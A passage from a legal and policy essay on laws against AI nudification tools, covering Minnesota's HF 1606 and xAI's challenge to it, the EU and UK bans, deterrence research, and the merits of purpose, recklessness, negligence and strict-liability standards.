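- The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The money pays for services for crime victims.
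- The person shown can sue for up to three times their losses, and for punitive damages.

The law has no mental element. A company is liable even if it did not know about the image and had tried to prevent it, and even if the person shown had asked for it. If users sent a tool a million requests for fake nudes and its filters stopped all but one in ten thousand, the hundred that got through could cost the company up to $50 million. A judge can impose less than the maximum, so the company's efforts could reduce what it pays, but they would not remove its liability.

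The law exempts tools that require the user's "technical skill", meaning that a human shapes the result through substantial use of individual technological or artistic skill and judgment. Someone who paints a nude body onto a photo by hand in Photoshop is therefore not using a forbidden tool. A button in the same program that did the work automatically would probably fall outside the exemption. So might a free image model that is difficult to install, because the exemption concerns skill in shaping the picture, not skill in installing software.

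The exemption makes liability depend on how easy the tool is to use. A skilled retoucher can humiliate a woman just as badly, but few people have that skill and the work takes time. Molly Kelly, another victim, told the legislators that a twelve-year-old could make a fake of a classmate in the time it takes to walk between lessons.

### What xAI and the state argue

xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists only First Amendment theories in its claim. The company did not rely on Section 230, the platform immunity that X had invoked against Minnesota's election deepfake law. It is a weaker shield for a company whose own software produces the image, and HF 1606 leaves it untouched in any case.

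xAI's first objection is to the breadth of "intimate part". The legislature borrowed the term from the state's law on sexual assault, where it includes the inner thigh, the buttocks and the breast. xAI says it could therefore cover pictures of shirtless men or of people in swimwear. Gizmodo reports one of its examples, an AI picture that turns J.D. Pritzker, the governor of Illinois, and Chris Christie, who used to govern New Jersey, into sumo wrestlers.

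The state replies that it is protecting people's choice of how to appear, not regulating nudity itself. A competitive swimmer photographed in trunks chose to be seen in them, but a man photographed fully clothed did not. This argument is persuasive when a colleague makes a fake image of a woman in a bikini to embarrass her. It is less persuasive for images of governors. The state also suggests that the Minnesota Supreme Court could interpret the term more narrowly.

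The state also argues that the realism test exempts parody because nobody reasonably takes a parody for fact, but the test concerns only whether the body part looks like the person's own. No one would believe that the two governors had wrestled each other, but some people might believe that the bare chests were theirs. The state's lawyers also say that a satirist who wants to show a politician as a shirtless strongman can use Photoshop, which would be unnecessary advice if the realism test already protected the satirist.

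xAI also objects that Minnesota's law has no exception for consent. "The state would punish xAI for allowing a user to nudify themselves," its lawyer Robert Dunn told the court in August, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban*. He suggested that legislators could focus on consent and distribution and add a safe harbour that gives immunity to platforms acting in good faith.

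The state's lawyers answer that an adult who wants a nude photo of herself can take one. They draw a comparison with a ruling on software that breaks DVD copy protection, in which the judges observed that a teacher could show a clip in class using an ordinary player. The comparison fails for a patient who wants to see how she might look after breast reconstruction, because she can't photograph a body she doesn't yet have. Leaving out consent does have a practical advantage. A tool can't easily check whether the person who uploads a photo is the woman in it or has her permission, and a user who wanted a fake of a colleague would tick a box claiming consent.

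xAI's third objection is the one about fault. It says it already prohibits users from nudifying real people, blocks attempts and sues some who evade its filters, yet the law treats it like a company that sets out to make fake nudes. The state's answer is short. Its lawyers say that the objection fails because xAI has admitted how much illegal material its users make, and that the company "cannot play the proverbial ostrich" about the natural consequences of its technology.

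That argument is about what xAI knows. If it is right, xAI might be liable under a law that required knowledge or recklessness, but it doesn't justify punishing a supplier who knows nothing and has taken every sensible precaution. No such supplier is before the court, and the state can reply that xAI must show that a substantial share of the law's applications are unconstitutional, which takes more than a few hypothetical examples. But xAI's position is awkward too, because a company that reports tens of thousands of cases to the authorities gives the state evidence of its knowledge. A rule that treats such reports as proof of guilt could discourage companies from looking for abuse.

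Much depends on whether the First Amendment applies. The state says that Grok's image tool is not speech, and that HF 1606 regulates what a tool can do, as other laws regulate lock picks or the computer code for printing guns. If a court agrees, *Smith v. California* gives xAI little help, because the Supreme Court protected a bookseller who had not read his stock but accepted strict liability for grocers. xAI replies that the law depends on the content of the picture, since it applies when a user edits a photo to show an intimate part but not when the user softens the lighting. This is a serious objection, because nobody can tell whether a tool has broken the law without looking at the image it produced. If the court treats the tool as more like a bookshop than a grocer, the state will have to explain why *Smith* and *Counterman* don't require some mental element.

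The state argues that no other approach would work because users are too hard to reach. "The repercussions only happen after the fact," Assistant Attorney General Janine Kimble told the court. Someone has to find the image and report it, and the user has to be within reach of a court. Her office's brief quotes *Grokster* to argue that when many people misuse a product, the only practical course may be to pursue its distributor. But the Supreme Court's rule in that case required proof that the distributor meant to promote the misuse. The justices added that a failure to filter would not be enough by itself if the product had substantial lawful uses.

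On 18 August the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which lets the federal government give its view without joining a case. The department took no position on whether the judge should block the law, but criticised how the legislature had written it. It contrasted HF 1606 with federal law, which requires a person to act knowingly, exempts matters of public concern and, for adults, applies only without consent. It argued that an image of a shirtless man in a swimming pool would be lawful under federal law but could break Minnesota's. It also cited President Trump's preference for one national standard over "50 discordant state ones".

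The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the TAKE IT DOWN Act's criminal offence applies to people who publish images or threaten to, while HF 1606 applies to the owners of tools. Congress hasn't regulated the tools, so the federal law isn't an example of a narrower rule for them. But a state could add all three limits that the Justice Department named, so Minnesota's legislators still have an objection to answer.

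### The rulings so far

No court has yet decided whether HF 1606 is constitutional. On 31 July, Judge Donovan Frank refused xAI's request for a temporary restraining order. His *Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) noted that xAI had filed nearly three months after the governor signed the law and three days before it took effect, which suggested that the harm was not immediate.

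On 4 September the judge refused a preliminary injunction, which would have lasted for the rest of the lawsuit. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes his findings that xAI would have acted sooner if it "genuinely feared irreparable harm" and that the public interest tipped "steeply" towards the state. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) confirms that he did not decide the First Amendment question. Mary Franson, the legislator who challenged the state's election deepfake law, had also lost her request for a preliminary injunction because of delay.

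By then xAI had changed Grok. *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that xAI told the court it had switched off nudification for Minnesota users and was now blocking over 10% more of their image-editing requests. These changes weakened its claim that it needed urgent relief. The episode also suggests that a company can do more than its own rules had required. It doesn't show how many of the newly blocked requests were lawful, which matters to the free-speech argument.

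xAI appealed on the day of the ruling. Frank refused to suspend the law during the appeal, as Miller (2026), in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal*, reported on 9 September. The Eighth Circuit disagreed with him. On 2 October it granted xAI an injunction that lasts while the appeal continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order was a single sentence without reasons, as Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) notes.

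Judges normally consider the appellant's chance of winning before they grant such an injunction, so the judges here may have thought xAI had a serious constitutional argument. They may also have disagreed with Frank about the delay or the harm. The appeal may not settle the mental element for AI companies, though Kosseff thought it could. The Eighth Circuit could decide only whether Frank was right to refuse the injunction and leave the constitutional question to him.

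xAI had asked Frank to stop the state from enforcing the law against xAI, though news reports describe the whole law as on hold. The defendant is the attorney general, so an order against him would not ordinarily prevent a woman from bringing her own suit against the owner of a tool.

### The European Union: purpose or missing safeguards

The European Union's ban on nudification tools has applied since 2 December 2026. It is part of an amendment to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* lists three things that the amendment forbids:

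- Selling or releasing an AI system in the EU for the purpose of creating sexual images of children, or intimate or sexually explicit images of an identifiable person without that person's consent.
- Selling or releasing a system without reasonable safety measures to prevent it from creating such material.
- Using a system professionally for the purpose of creating such material.

The ban covers video and audio as well as pictures. The law firm Paul Weiss says the rule on safety measures applies where such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". The word "reproducible" suggests that an investigator would need to get similar material from the tool more than once. On that reading, a company with good filters would not break the law just because one determined user got past them once.

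xAI says Minnesota's law lacks limits based on consent, foreseeability and reasonable safeguards. ComplexDiscovery describes the EU's penalties as the AI Act's top tier, which means up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Authorities must consider whether a breach was intentional or negligent when they set a fine.

In April, before the ban's wording was final, the civil-society group AlgorithmWatch (2026), which studies automated decision-making, argued that providers with appropriate safeguards should not be liable for misuse by other people or for jailbreaks, which are tricks that get round a system's restrictions. The final wording largely meets that concern for companies that run their tools on their own computers. It is harder to apply to developers of open models, because anyone who downloads one can remove its filters. If authorities decided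 that filters a user can delete are never adequate, they would effectively ban open models that can produce realistic nudes.

EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, accepts in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the harm is real but calls the ban rushed. It says the EU bypassed the proper procedure for adding prohibitions to the AI Act. It also points out that companies can still export systems from the EU that they may not sell there.

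### The United Kingdom: what the tool appears to be for

Section 99 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* amends the Sexual Offences Act 2003 to make it a crime to supply nudification tools. Hanson and Levitt (2026), the ministers who announced the offence to the House of Lords, explain that a person commits it by making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply a tool if "a reasonable person would consider" that its purpose is to generate fake intimate images or help someone do so.

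This is an objective test of purpose. Prosecutors don't have to prove what the developer privately wanted, so he can't escape liability by saying that he built the app for medical illustration if its design and marketing plainly suggest otherwise. The Fraud Act's offence of supplying articles for fraud is harder for prosecutors to prove, because it depends on what the supplier himself knew or intended.

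*Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 72* (2026) creates a separate offence of making or adapting something "for use for creating" images of child sexual abuse. The section was not yet in force when the government published the version cited here.

The law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) describes the nudification offence as aimed at people who provide and distribute software that removes clothes from pictures of real people. The supplier of a general image tool is unlikely to commit the offence, even if it is careless about filters, because a reasonable person would think the tool was for making pictures of all kinds. The UK relies on regulation for such tools. UKTN reports that the Act requires AI chatbots such as Grok to protect users from illegal content, including sexual deepfakes.

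The three laws differ in how they would treat a supplier whose customer used its tool to make a realistic nude of a woman without her consent. The Minnesota column applies only if that state's law survives xAI's challenge.

| Supplier | Minnesota | European Union | UK offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| App sold for undressing people in photos | Liable | Banned | Guilty |
| General image tool with weak filters | Liable | Banned if such images are foreseeable and reproducible | Probably not guilty |
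| General image tool with strong filters that one user beat | Liable | Probably lawful | Not guilty |
| Photo editor that needs a skilled user | Not liable | Probably lawful | Not guilty |

### Dedicated apps and general-purpose models

Purpose is easy to prove against a dedicated undressing app because the app can do almost nothing else. Its name, advertisements and price list usually describe undressing people, and its developers chose a model that would do that. RAINN cites a study in which fewer than half of such apps asked whether the person shown had consented. Prosecutors could use an app's failure to ask as evidence of what its owner expected. An app that did ask could still be a dedicated tool, because a consent tick box is easy to add.

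Prosecutors have much less evidence of intent against the developer of a general-purpose model. xAI says people use Grok to make colouring pages and restore family photographs, and clothes shops can also use a model's ability to change the clothes in a picture. Developers don't normally program a general model to produce nudes. It learns to from training on huge numbers of pictures, some of them nude, so there may be no instruction to show a jury like those used to convict the trader Michael Coscia. The developer will also have a written policy against nudifying real people, as xAI does.

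Prosecutors can look at the choices the company made after it saw what the tool could do. The company might have to explain why it launched an explicit mode, removed a filter that had worked, or left a known workaround unfixed for months while subscriptions rose. Minnesota's lawyers point to Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes, which SpaceX described to investors as a risk. Customers may use a mode for sexual images to make pictures of invented people, but a company that sells such a mode without a reliable way to prevent fake nudes of real people has taken an obvious risk.

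Many tools also change category as people adapt them. The Next Web mentions research showing that the software behind undress apps often comes from sites such as Hugging Face, where developers share AI models. Suppose a university releases a general image model, and a stranger trains it further on nudes and sells the result as an undress app. Under all three laws, the stranger has supplied a dedicated tool and the university has not. But the university could face a claim under Minnesota's law if it still owned or controlled the software, and under the EU's law it would have to show that its safeguards were reasonable.

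A test based on the supplier's purpose works well against undress apps but badly against a large company that tolerates misuse because its tool is popular. Such a company may not want anyone to make fake nudes, yet still spend too little to stop them. A test based on safeguards would cover this company too, because an investigator could send the tool a thousand requests for fake nudes of consenting volunteers and count how many it produces, without having to prove why the company let any through.

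## Which standard deters without punishing ordinary users

A regulator knows which company's image tool to test, but people who make fakes are much harder to find. Even if violations of a law are easy to prove, it may deter few of these people, and it may also punish others who did nothing wrong. Economists have a simple model of how punishment deters, and arithmetic can give a rough estimate of how many ordinary users a rule would punish by mistake.

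### The expected penalty

Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, started the economic study of law enforcement by treating offenders as people who weigh what they gain from a crime against what they risk. Their risk, the expected penalty, is the product of three numbers:

Expected penalty = chance of being identified × chance of conviction once identified × size of the penalty

The chance of being identified depends on things like account records, metadata and whether the victim recognises a photo she sent to only a few people. The mental element affects only the chance of conviction once police have a suspect, which also depends on the quality of the other evidence and the victim's willingness to testify. The penalty is the sentence or fine, though a person may fear losing a job more than either.

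The table uses invented figures, because nobody has measured these chances for deepfakes.

| Rule | Identified | Convicted once identified | Share of makers punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutors must prove malice | 2% | 40% | 0.8% |
| No malice requirement | 2% | 80% | 1.6% |
| Malice requirement, better identification | 10% | 40% | 4% |
| No malice requirement, better identification | 10% | 80% | 8% |

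If every convicted maker spent six months in prison, the expected penalty per maker would be about a day and a half with a malice requirement, three days without it, and a week if the requirement stayed but five times as many makers were identified. With 2% identified, no change to the intent requirement could punish more than 2% of makers.

A legislature could also raise the expected penalty by lengthening sentences, which costs less than hiring investigators. Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law* (2003) compares a 20% chance of losing $1,000 with a 40% chance of losing $500. Both cost $200 on average, so they equally deter a person who is indifferent to risk, while a cautious person fears the larger, rarer loss more. On this theory, a two-and-a-half-year sentence with 2% of makers identified would deter at least as well as a six-month sentence with 10%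 identified.

### Certainty and severity

Real offenders seem to respond more to the certainty of being caught than to the severity of the punishment, as Nagin concluded from a review of the research in *Deterrence*. California's "three strikes" law threatened 25 years or more in prison for a third serious offence, and it cut arrests among people with two strikes by about 20%, though probably at a cost far above the benefit. A programme in Richmond, Virginia, that sent gun offenders to federal courts for much longer sentences had no apparent effect. In Florida, offending barely changed when young people turned 18 and faced adult punishment. But in a randomised trial with people who owed court fines, the threat of a short and almost certain spell in jail persuaded many to pay. Chalfin and McCrary (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence*, found considerable evidence that crime responds to policing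 and far less that it responds to the severity of punishment.

Nagin points out that the certainty of punishment depends on several separate chances: that police catch the offender, that prosecutors charge him, that a court convicts him and that a judge punishes him. Almost all the evidence concerns the chance of being caught, which makes sense if people fear the arrest itself, since it can lose them friends and a career whatever the court decides. There is therefore little evidence that raising the conviction rate from 40% to 80% would deter anyone, and conviction is the only step that a lower mental element directly makes more likely. A lower mental element might help indirectly if police, expecting more convictions, investigated more cases.

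The effects of certainty are also modest. Tyler (2024) describes a study of drug laws in *Perceptual Deterrence*, in which people's estimates of their risk explained about 5% of the variation in drug use. He cites a suggestion that a risk below roughly 30% has little or no effect on behaviour. Every figure in the last column of the table is far below that. But people respond to the risk they perceive, which may be much higher than the actual risk. Publicity about a crackdown on drunk driving reduced the offence until drivers realised that police were still unlikely to catch them.

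Tyler also reports that deterrence works better for crimes committed for money than for crimes of emotion. Fraudsters and people who sell undress apps should therefore be easier to deter than a man who posts a fake of his former girlfriend right after a quarrel. Mears and Stafford (2025), in *Getting Deterrence Right*, are more sceptical of the deterrence literature. They argue that certainty, severity and speed work in combination, while researchers usually study one at a time. They also argue that it remains unclear when legal punishment deters. A harsher sentence, for example, may have almost no effect if offenders are very unlikely to be caught.

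Most of this research concerns street crime and visible police, and it may not apply to someone alone with a laptop. Nagin notes that when German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in 1944, robberies rose sharply but frauds rose much less. He thinks police deter mainly by being present where crimes might happen, and he doubts that better detective work afterwards raises the risk of arrest much. The closest online equivalent to a police presence is a filter that refuses the request.

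Other evidence suggests that making offenders easier to identify can deter crime without patrols. After Denmark began collecting DNA from people charged with serious crimes, their later convictions fell by 42%, according to a Washington Monthly account of the economist Jennifer Doleac's work. These people knew the police could identify them next time. Someone who has to pay for an image tool with their own bank card is in a similar position, but someone running an open model at home is not.

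### What has happened since the new laws

There is little research on whether laws on intimate images reduce abuse. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied three websites that host sexual deepfakes around the time of two events. The US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 28 April 2025, and a week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for such material, shut down after a service provider dropped it. To estimate what would have happened without these events, they built a "synthetic control" for each deepfake section. This was a weighted average of other pornography sections on the same site, and it had followed the same trend as the deepfake section beforehand.

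Activity did not fall. Over the next five months, one site received about 737 more posts a week than predicted, and about 111 more new contributors. A board for sexual requests on 4chan, an anonymous forum, received about 3,300 more posts a week. In a sample of 1,000 threads there, 86% opened with a request for a sexual fake, usually of a private person such as a classmate or a wife. On the third site, the number of posts labelled as AI-generated rose, but the numbers labelled as fakes or celebrities did not change significantly.

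The study doesn't show that the Act backfired. Some of the rise may have come from former MrDeepfakes users moving to other sites, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro could not separate the effect of the shutdown from that of the vote. On the first site, the rise began in March, before either event. Image generators were also improving, which would increase the number of fakes but not of other pornography. Most importantly, the data end in September 2025, seven months before the first conviction under the Act, so the study measured only people's reaction to the threat of conviction.

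Users of these forums knew about the laws but were not worried by them. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) examined about 282,000 comments on 4chan and 78,000 posts and comments on Reddit from June to November 2025. In October a 4chan user asked whether anyone had been arrested under the new American law, and another answered no. Police had arrested James Strahler in June, and federal prosecutors had charged him. In August another user wrote that sexual fakes of celebrities were still legal in Britain. Making them was still legal, because that offence was not yet in force, but sharing them had been a crime since January 2024. People who are wrong about what is illegal, or who think nobody gets caught, won't be deterred by a change in what prosecutors must prove.

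England offers a rough before-and-after comparison, because it dropped the requirement of intent to cause distress from its sharing offence in January 2024. According to police figures collected by the charity Refuge, the share of recorded intimate image abuse cases that led to a charge or summons fell from 5.8% in 2021–22 to 4.5% in 2024–25. If the old requirement had been the main obstacle, the share should have risen. But the number of recorded offences also grew, partly because police began to record the new offences. End Violence Against Women's *Latest data shows image-based abuse and cyberflashing are behind increase* (2025) attributes about 13,000 additional offences in a year to sharing and cyberflashing together. More people may therefore have been charged even though the share fell, and some recent cases may still lead to charges.

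Of the 21,905 offences in the English figures, recorded between July 2021 and February 2026, 56% ended without a charge although police had identified a suspect. In more than half of those, the victim had withdrawn or could not support the investigation further. Victims who report usually have some idea who did it, and most of these images were probably real, so the figures are weak evidence about people who make fakes anonymously. But they suggest that supporting victims through an investigation could produce more convictions than rewording the offence again.

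### Ordinary users and the cost of error

Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10,000 people make realistic altered images of real people, and that 300 of them are abusers. The other 9,700 retouch wedding photos, try on clothes, make jokes or edit pictures of friends who agreed. If all of them came to trial under a rule that led courts to punish 95% of the abusers and 2% of everyone else, the courts would punish 285 abusers and 194 other people. About two in five of those convicted would be ordinary users. The share is this high despite the 2% error rate because ordinary users outnumber abusers by more than 30 to one.

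A law with a purpose requirement might convict only 60% of the abusers (180 people) and 0.1% of the ordinary users (about ten). The broader rule would punish 105 more abusers, but also 184 more people who had abused nobody. Anyone who agrees with the maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer should reject the broader rule.

The result depends heavily on who uses the tool. If the 10,000 people were customers of an undress app and 9,000 of them were abusers, the same broad rule would punish 8,550 abusers and only 20 others. A strict intent requirement therefore helps users of general image tools much more than users of nudification tools.

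Ordinary users are also easier to find than abusers. Shavell notes that people who intend harm are more likely to plan how to avoid being caught, whereas a person who sees nothing wrong in a picture posts it under his own name. Suppose police identify 2% of the abusers in the first example but 20% of the ordinary users. The broad rule would then punish about six abusers and 39 ordinary users.

Fear of punishment affects many more people than punishment does. In Shavell's model, strict liability gives people the right incentives if the penalty equals the harm they cause. If the penalty is larger, they give up activities that do more good than harm. A rule that requires fault avoids this if courts judge fault accurately, because a person who behaves properly faces no penalty. The problem is worse when few offenders are identified, because a legislature that raises penalties to compensate also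 frightens people who would never abuse anyone.

The model fits speech poorly, even when the penalty is right. It assumes that a person weighs the harm of an act against his own gain. But a satirist gains far less from his video than its viewers do together, so he will drop a worthwhile joke to avoid even a modest risk of a penalty.

### The case for each standard

Supporters of a purpose requirement often rely on fair labelling, the principle that a conviction should accurately describe to the public what someone did. Calling both a person who set out to ruin a woman and a person who forwarded a stupid picture sexual offenders misleads anyone who later reads their records about how different their conduct was. A purpose requirement can also protect people who share material for honest reasons from prosecution.

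Shavell adds an economic case for heavier penalties when people intend harm. They are more likely to succeed and tend to cause more harm. They also gain more from the crime, which makes them harder to deter, and they take more trouble to avoid being caught.

Some of these reasons are weaker for generated images. A gunman who means to kill aims better than one who doesn't, but a nude that a boy makes as a joke is as realistic as one that a harasser makes, and can spread as far. Intent is still relevant, because a harasser is more likely to send the picture to the victim's employer and to do it again. That justifies a longer sentence for harassers, but not acquitting everyone else. A legislature can also satisfy fair labelling by creating two offences with different names.

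A recklessness standard applies only to people who are aware of a risk, and they are the only people the threat of punishment can make think again. New Zealand uses this standard for real intimate images. Wynn Williams' *Act amendment a game changer for victims of revenge pornography* explains that it is an offence to post one "without reasonable excuse" while knowing that the person shown has not consented, or being reckless about whether they have. Police don't have to prove harm, and the maximum sentence is two years in prison, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Justice's *Changes to New Zealand’s Harmful Digital Communications Law*.

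Deepfakes in New Zealand still fall under an older rule that requires an intent to cause harm. Convictions are possible under that rule, and a court has now sentenced someone for creating and sharing deepfake pornography. 1News' *First NZ sentencing for creating, sharing deepfake porn images* (2026) reports that a bill that unanimously passed its first reading in May 2026 would add images that someone "created, synthesised or altered" to the legal definition of an intimate recording. Prosecutors would then no longer have to prove an intent to cause harm.

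Critics of a recklessness standard say that it rewards people for not thinking about consent. Under it, a man who habitually forwards nudes without wondering whether the women consented is innocent, while a man who had doubts and forwarded them anyway is guilty. The objection is fair, but it applies mainly to people who forward images. Someone who uploads a colleague's photo to make a nude of her will struggle to persuade a jury that he never thought about her consent.

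A negligence standard, or a requirement that any belief in consent be reasonable, answers that objection. It makes people ask before they act, which takes one message if they know the person. It is also easier to apply, because jurors can decide what a reasonable person would have believed without working out what the defendant thought.

A negligence standard can't influence a person when he fails to notice a risk, but it may make people more careful generally if they know about it. It works less well when the person shown is a stranger, because a user can't contact an unidentified woman to check with her. Jurors who know how badly she suffered may also struggle to accept that a reasonable person could have missed the signs. For election fakes, the standard punishes people who believed the fake was real. In the United States, it can also be challenged under *Counterman*.

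Strict liability is easier to enforce than fault-based liability. Shavell explains that a court applying fault-based liability has to weigh an act's likely harm against its benefits, while under strict liability it needs to know only the harm. He accepts that strict liability crimes may be justified where courts find it very hard to tell desirable acts from undesirable ones. A supporter of strict liability could say that a private fake nude has almost no value, so courts would lose little by not weighing it against the harm.

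If courts can't distinguish good acts from bad ones, they will punish both under strict liability. The argument for strict liability is therefore strongest where almost all the acts are bad, as with an undress app, and weakest for general image tools and politics, where most uses are lawful.

### Overcriminalisation and selective prosecution

When an offence is so broad that many ordinary people commit it, prosecutors can't charge them all. The police then decide who counts as a criminal, which the legislature should have decided. If the law requires proof of purpose, a prosecutor who wants to charge a political opponent for sharing a fake needs some evidence of malice, whereas under strict liability the post itself is enough.

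A purpose requirement doesn't remove this danger, because satirists often mean to humiliate politicians. They also need an exception for political commentary. Medeiros and colleagues raise a similar concern about the removal duty in the TAKE IT DOWN Act, because a single federal agency enforces the duty and could choose whom to target.

Arbitrary enforcement may also weaken the law. Tyler reviews research finding that people's belief in the fairness of police and courts affects whether they obey the law more than their fear of punishment does. People who trust the authorities are more likely to report crimes. If teenagers saw the police charge one boy for a picture that dozens of others had shared, some might decide that punishment was a matter of luck, and victims might be less willing to come forward.

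### The five cases

The table applies each standard to the five test cases, with separate rows for forwarding a fake nude and forwarding a fake political clip. The mental element concerns something different in each case. For intimate images, the purpose column requires an aim to harm the person shown, and the recklessness and negligence columns concern her lack of consent. For political fakes, the columns concern whether the person meant, foresaw or should have foreseen that the fake would deceive people. For the company, they concern whether its tool makes nudes of people who haven't agreed.

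| Person | Purpose | Recklessness | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harasser who posts sexual fakes | Liable | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Teenager who shows friends a fake nude "as a joke" | Not liable, unless he meant to degrade her | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Person who forwards a fake nude, believing it real | Not liable, unless he meant to harm her | Liable if he suspected she hadn't agreed | Usually liable | Liable |
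| Person who forwards a fake political clip, believing it real | Not liable | Not liable | Liable if the signs were obvious | Liable |
| Parodist who labels his fake | Not liable | Not liable, unless he expected the label to fail | Not liable if the label is clear | Liable, unless the law exempts labelled fakes |
| Company with a general image tool | Not liable | Liable if it saw a serious risk and had no good reason to take it | Liable if its safeguards were poor | Liable for every fake |

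The harasser is liable under every standard, so only identification matters in his case. A purpose standard produces the worst result in the case of the teenager, who knew his classmate hadn't agreed. Strict liability produces the worst results for the parodist and the person fooled by a political clip. Recklessness produces a tolerable result for every individual, if the law deals with the teenager's age separately through diversion and lighter sentences.

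For the company, recklessness and negligence are nearly the same standard. Any large operator knows that some users attempt abuse, so it is nearly always aware of the risk. Its liability then depends on whether it was justified in running the tool anyway, which a court can judge only by looking at its safeguards.

### Combining standards

Legislatures can combine standards in a graded law. England's law on sharing intimate images punishes anyone who lacks a reasonable belief in consent, with a longer sentence for a harmful purpose. The evidence that severity deters weakly suggests that a short maximum sentence for the basic offence gives up little deterrence. A short maximum also limits the damage when a court convicts an ordinary user by mistake. However, prosecutors can threaten a defendant with the serious charge to make him plead guilty to the basic one. Short sentences can also make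 evidence harder to get, as British police have found with American platforms.

Civil claims can supplement a criminal offence with a lower mental element and an easier standard of proof. Colorado's 2025 law on intimate deepfakes provides both criminal and civil liability, and DU-CAID, a research project that tracks AI legislation, considers it one of the strongest state laws. An award of damages doesn't label the defendant a criminal, so a mistaken judgment does him less harm. But Shavell (1985), in *Criminal Law and the Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent*, pointed out that the threat of losing money can't deter someone who has too little of it. A potential $150,000 award does little to deter a teenager with no savings. Civil claims also demand more of victims, many of whom already drop out of police investigations.

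A money award does not remove the image. EPIC's *State Revenge Porn Policy*, a guide by an American privacy group, argues that criminal liability is not enough without a way to remove images. A court can order even a person who did nothing wrong to remove an image, so this remedy needs no mental element.

A legislature can keep an offence broad and let the accused avoid conviction by proving a defence, as England does with "reasonable excuse". This makes sense where the accused has the evidence, such as a message in which a woman agreed to the picture. But jurors who think the excuse is as likely to be true as false must then convict, whereas they would have to acquit if the prosecution had to disprove it. In *Ashcroft*, its 2002 ruling on computer-generated images, the U.S. Supreme Court saw serious constitutional difficulty in making a speaker prove that his speech was lawful.

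A compromise is to require the accused to produce some evidence of an excuse, which the prosecution must then disprove. English courts already treat self-defence this way. A researcher who tests image tools would only need to produce some evidence of the research, and prosecutors would have to prove that it was a pretext.

Police can also warn people before they charge them. Suppose an officer tells a boy that the girl in a picture has objected and that sharing it again is a crime. If he shares it again, he can no longer say that he didn't think about her consent, so he is acting knowingly rather than carelessly. A warning also fits the evidence on the certainty of being caught, because he now knows that the police know who he is.

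The best research on warnings concerns gangs. In "focused deterrence" programmes, such as Boston's Operation Ceasefire in the 1990s, police told gang members in person which crimes would bring a response and then carried out the threat. *Focused deterrence can reduce crime*, a review of 50 evaluations, found a 23% reduction in crime on average. Those programmes combined warnings with other measures, and street gangs differ from school group chats, so the effect may not be the same size. Warnings suit teenagers and people who forward pictures, but they do nothing about anonymous users, and it would be wrong to offer one to a harasser simply because police had not caught him before.

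### Strict duties on companies, with a safeguards defence

The formula gives a different result for companies. A business that sells an image tool under its own name can hardly hide, so regulators don't have to get better at identifying it, and the standard of liability matters much more. Shavell's point about assets also helps deterrence here, since a large company can pay.

Companies respond to legal risk. The University of Michigan School of Information's *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* describes a test in which its researchers posted AI-generated nudes of invented people on X. X removed all 25 images they reported as copyright infringements within 25 hours, but none of those they reported under its own policy on non-consensual nudity within three weeks. Under American copyright law, a platform that ignores a valid notice can lose its protection from liability,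 whatever its intent. The TAKE IT DOWN Act now puts similar pressure on platforms to remove intimate images.

Under pure strict liability, a company that pays for every fake nude but loses little by refusing a lawful request will refuse anything doubtful. A legislature can reduce this problem by making the company liable for each fake unless it proves that its safeguards were reasonable. The regulator then doesn't have to prove what anyone at the company thought, and the company knows that good filters will protect it.

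The defence works only if companies can predict what will count as reasonable. A regulator could publish its test in advance, with limits on how many fake nudes a tool may produce and how many lawful requests it may refuse. The second limit would protect ordinary users, whose interests no one represents when a company tightens its filters.

Such duties won't reach everyone. Medeiros and colleagues found that after the model-sharing site Civitai banned models of real people, users moved them to file-sharing services. On Reddit, mentions of the most heavily promoted nudification app fell sharply after the app changed its terms to let it withdraw users' rewards, though some users moved to rivals. The 4chan users preferred to run models on their own computers, where no company can refuse a request.

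Those users often learned how from other people. Medeiros and colleagues identified 71 people who began posting fakes during the study, and 40 of them had previously exchanged messages with someone who taught the method or shared the files. Teachers wrote only 1.3% of the posts, and American federal law doesn't specifically cover them. A law against such teaching would need to require proof that the teacher at least knew the reader planned to make fakes of people who hadn't agreed, because an illustrator who wants to train a model on her own drawings needs much the same instructions.
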